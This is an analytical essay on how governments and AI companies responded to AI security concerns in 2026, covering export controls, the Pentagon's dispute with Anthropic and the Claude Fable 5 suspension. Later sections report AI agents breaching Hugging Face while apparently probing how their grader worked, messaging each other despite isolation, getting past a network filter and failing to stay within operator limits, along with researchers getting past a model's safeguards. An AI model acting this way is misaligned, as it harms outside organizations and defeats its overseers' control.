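Chip export controls restrict companies more severely. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent letters to Nvidia and AMD requiring licences to sell their best AI chips to China, and in October it published general rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. It also gave export controls a permanent legal basis, whereas for much of the period between 2001 and 2018 they had rested on a national emergency that presidents renewed every year.

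The controls now depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes 2026 guidance that requires exporters to find out whether a customer, wherever it operates, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department can also loosen the rules without Congress, as it did in May 2025 when it dropped a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports by country.

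Chip controls are a mild case by the four questions. They block sales that companies want to make, and officials have imposed some of them through private letters, but Congress gave the department the power to do this. They closely match the state framing because they aim to keep a rival behind while still letting allies buy. They have lasted for years, though no president has declared that the nation's survival depends on keeping the chips from China.

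### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026. The designation barred the company's products from Pentagon contracts.

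Anthropic sued in two courts over its designations as a supply chain risk and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that the designation was unlawful and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

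Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one. The Washington judges decided that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

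Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved unclear points of law in his favour because national security was involved. The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

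This fear is reasonable, and no company has a right to a defence contract. But the Pentagon could have dealt with much of it by choosing another supplier. The designation goes further by stopping other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the ruling could let the government use a tool for excluding hostile suppliers against American companies whose limits on their technology inconvenience it.

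The Pentagon declared no emergency and announced the designation openly, but it skipped steps that the law requires before an exclusion. The Washington court called that error harmless. Skipping those steps makes the designation an extraordinary measure in one clear respect. If the California judge was right about free speech, it is extraordinary in a second respect too. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

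The Pentagon was concerned with military operations, while Anthropic's condition on surveillance would protect citizens from their own government. Neither claimed that the nation would fall if it lost the dispute. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established safety standards. By their reasoning, a model that might fail during a mission is a problem whoever makes it, and changing one company's contract terms would not solve it.

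### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In its opening section, he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order created a voluntary scheme under which companies can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the section creating the scheme does not authorize any mandatory licence.

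Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Claude Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organizations for cyberdefence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes his demand that the company apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access.

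*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick's order restricted foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials have given more than one reason for the export controls on Anthropic's latest models. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An unnamed official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release and lost the administration's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered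 export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company has an interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge whose account is right. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

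The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models, as well as computing power for testing them.

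The order's legal basis was new and uncertain. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

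The government could answer that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard essay disputes this because the rules already exclude finished software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay also notes that one regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a set list of countries. Under his order, nearly all foreigners would have needed a licence, including, for example, a Canadian nurse.

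Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 law and, if not, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the chance to fix the problem voluntarily. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review took place and that a letter of this kind did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He added that companies now knew the department had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. That threat makes the scheme less voluntary than the June order suggests.

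More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic accepts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

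Of all these American measures, the Fable 5 order went furthest beyond ordinary politics. Lutnick issued it in a confidential letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later, and it stopped a product that customers were already paying for. Whether he also bypassed Congress depends on how a court would read the 2018 law. But he gave no speech about national survival, and neither the public nor a legislature had to agree. The case therefore doesn't fit the Copenhagen School's sequence of claim, acceptance and measure, and fits much better with the Paris School's account of officials using the routine tools of their jobs.

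### Promises, a task force and European powers

At the end of September Trump returned to voluntary measures. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each of them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so it needs no emergency power and overrides nobody's rights.

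Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force. The choice suggests he sees AI largely as a matter for the security agencies, and it could lead to more secrecy. But appointing a coordinator is an ordinary act of government, and the announcement gave Clayton no publicly known power to stop a company or seize a model.

The European Union can do something much like what Lutnick did, but under published rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent, and it can challenge the decision in court. Legislators debated these powers for years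 before the Commission could use them. The Commission also seeks access to models by agreement. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic to examine a Mythos model.

| Measure | Emergency power | Legislature or its procedures bypassed | Secrecy | Rights or contracts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023 | Only for the cloud rules | New use of an old law, without a vote | Company reports confidential | Companies had to disclose tests |
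| US chip controls | No | No, because Congress waived the usual steps | Some private letters | Blocked sales |
| Pentagon designation | No | Yes, though one court called the error harmless | Little | Courts reached different results |
| Fable 5 order | No | Disputed | Yes, until the press obtained the letter | Access stopped for 18 days |
| White House accord | No | No | Little | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | No | Unclear | No |
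| EU powers over models | No | No | Mainly trade secrets | Possible recall, usually after a hearing |

None of the American measures after 2023 used a declared emergency. Officials relied on export and procurement laws that already gave them wide discretion. Anyone who judges the securitization of AI by emergency declarations would therefore miss both the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon's designation.

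### One breach, three kinds of danger

The breach of Hugging Face shows how much a framing depends on who is speaking. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks had probably carried it out. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the program grading them worked.

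Amodei presented the breach as a warning to humanity and called for three steps towards slower AI development, from using outside evaluators to coordinating with authoritarian governments.

The breach was harder to present as a danger to national security because no foreign power had ordered it. The case for presenting it that way became stronger in September, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. That month's talks with China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said covered uncontrolled agents, led to the channel for reporting incidents. OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and neither step treats the breach as an act of war.

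Hugging Face saw a danger to companies and the people who depend on them. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for affordable open tools for defenders rather than restrictions on capable models, a request that also suits a company whose business is sharing open models. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. The purpose of such an investigation is to find out what a particular company did wrong, as it might be after a chemical leak. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was also examining AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

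These speakers mostly made requests that suited the positions they already held. The treasury secretary called for negotiations with other governments, the senator for an investigation, and the head of an open platform for openness. Amodei is a partial exception, because he had rejected a pause in 2023 but the breach helped persuade him to support a slower pace. The requests overlap, since better testing and prompt incident reports would serve all of them.

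### What the laboratories stopped themselves

OpenAI responded most directly to the breach, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for good results) used to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

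On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

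These were private decisions, so they were not extraordinary measures in the sense used in securitization theory. Each company stopped its own work, used no public power and could restart whenever it chose. It did not need an audience to agree, because nobody outside the company had a right to its next training run.

The pauses are still useful evidence about what a government could require, because they show that a company can halt part of its training without closing. This weakens the claim that any limit on development would be unworkable. The pauses are weaker evidence about how well such halts work, because outsiders know only what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI decided both what to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume. A law could give those decisions to someone who would not profit from an early restart.

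### Whether the referent object explains the response

In 2026 the Trump administration cited American security or leadership to justify a voluntary testing scheme, an export order on one company's models, the exclusion of that company from defence work, and a voluntary accord. It wanted to protect the same country each time, so something other than the referent object (the thing said to need protection) must explain why the measures differed.

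Much of the difference comes from the threat that officials named and the powers available to them. Lutnick's department controls exports, and he named foreign military intelligence as the danger, so he required an export licence. Hegseth's department buys software, and he named an unreliable supplier, so he excluded the supplier. The EU adapted its existing product safety law. The Hugging Face breach had no foreign customer or hostile supplier behind it. Although it was an actual attack, no export order like the one on Fable 5 is publicly known to have followed, and OpenAI made the most important early decisions itself. (Such orders are confidential, so there could be one that nobody has published.)

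This supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that how speakers describe a threat matters more than whom they want to protect. They also list existing regulatory tools among the factors that lead governments to manage a danger as a continuing risk, but the Fable 5 order suggests that such tools can also make a sudden, drastic response easier. Two different referent objects can also lead to the same policy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the fear of extinction and the race with China have both been used to justify weaker safety standards for military AI.

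Hostility between the administration and Anthropic is another possible explanation. The two had been in dispute since at least March, one judge found unconstitutional retaliation, and an official blamed lost trust for the Fable 5 order. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, so hostility may have affected how harshly officials acted even if it did not create their concern about security.

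Knowing whose survival is said to be at stake still helps explain whom a measure restricts. Lutnick's order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while keeping it from a Canadian nurse, if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart. Distinguishing users by nationality makes little sense as a way to protect all of humanity, but more sense as a way to protect the United States. However, export law would have pushed Lutnick towards the same distinction whatever he feared.

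Export law treats foreign and domestic users differently because legislators wrote it to protect a state. Ideas about whose survival is at stake can therefore shape the response to a threat long before it appears, through the institutions that earlier fears produced. If a dangerous American model threatened everyone equally and had no foreign users, the commerce secretary might have no legal power to stop it.
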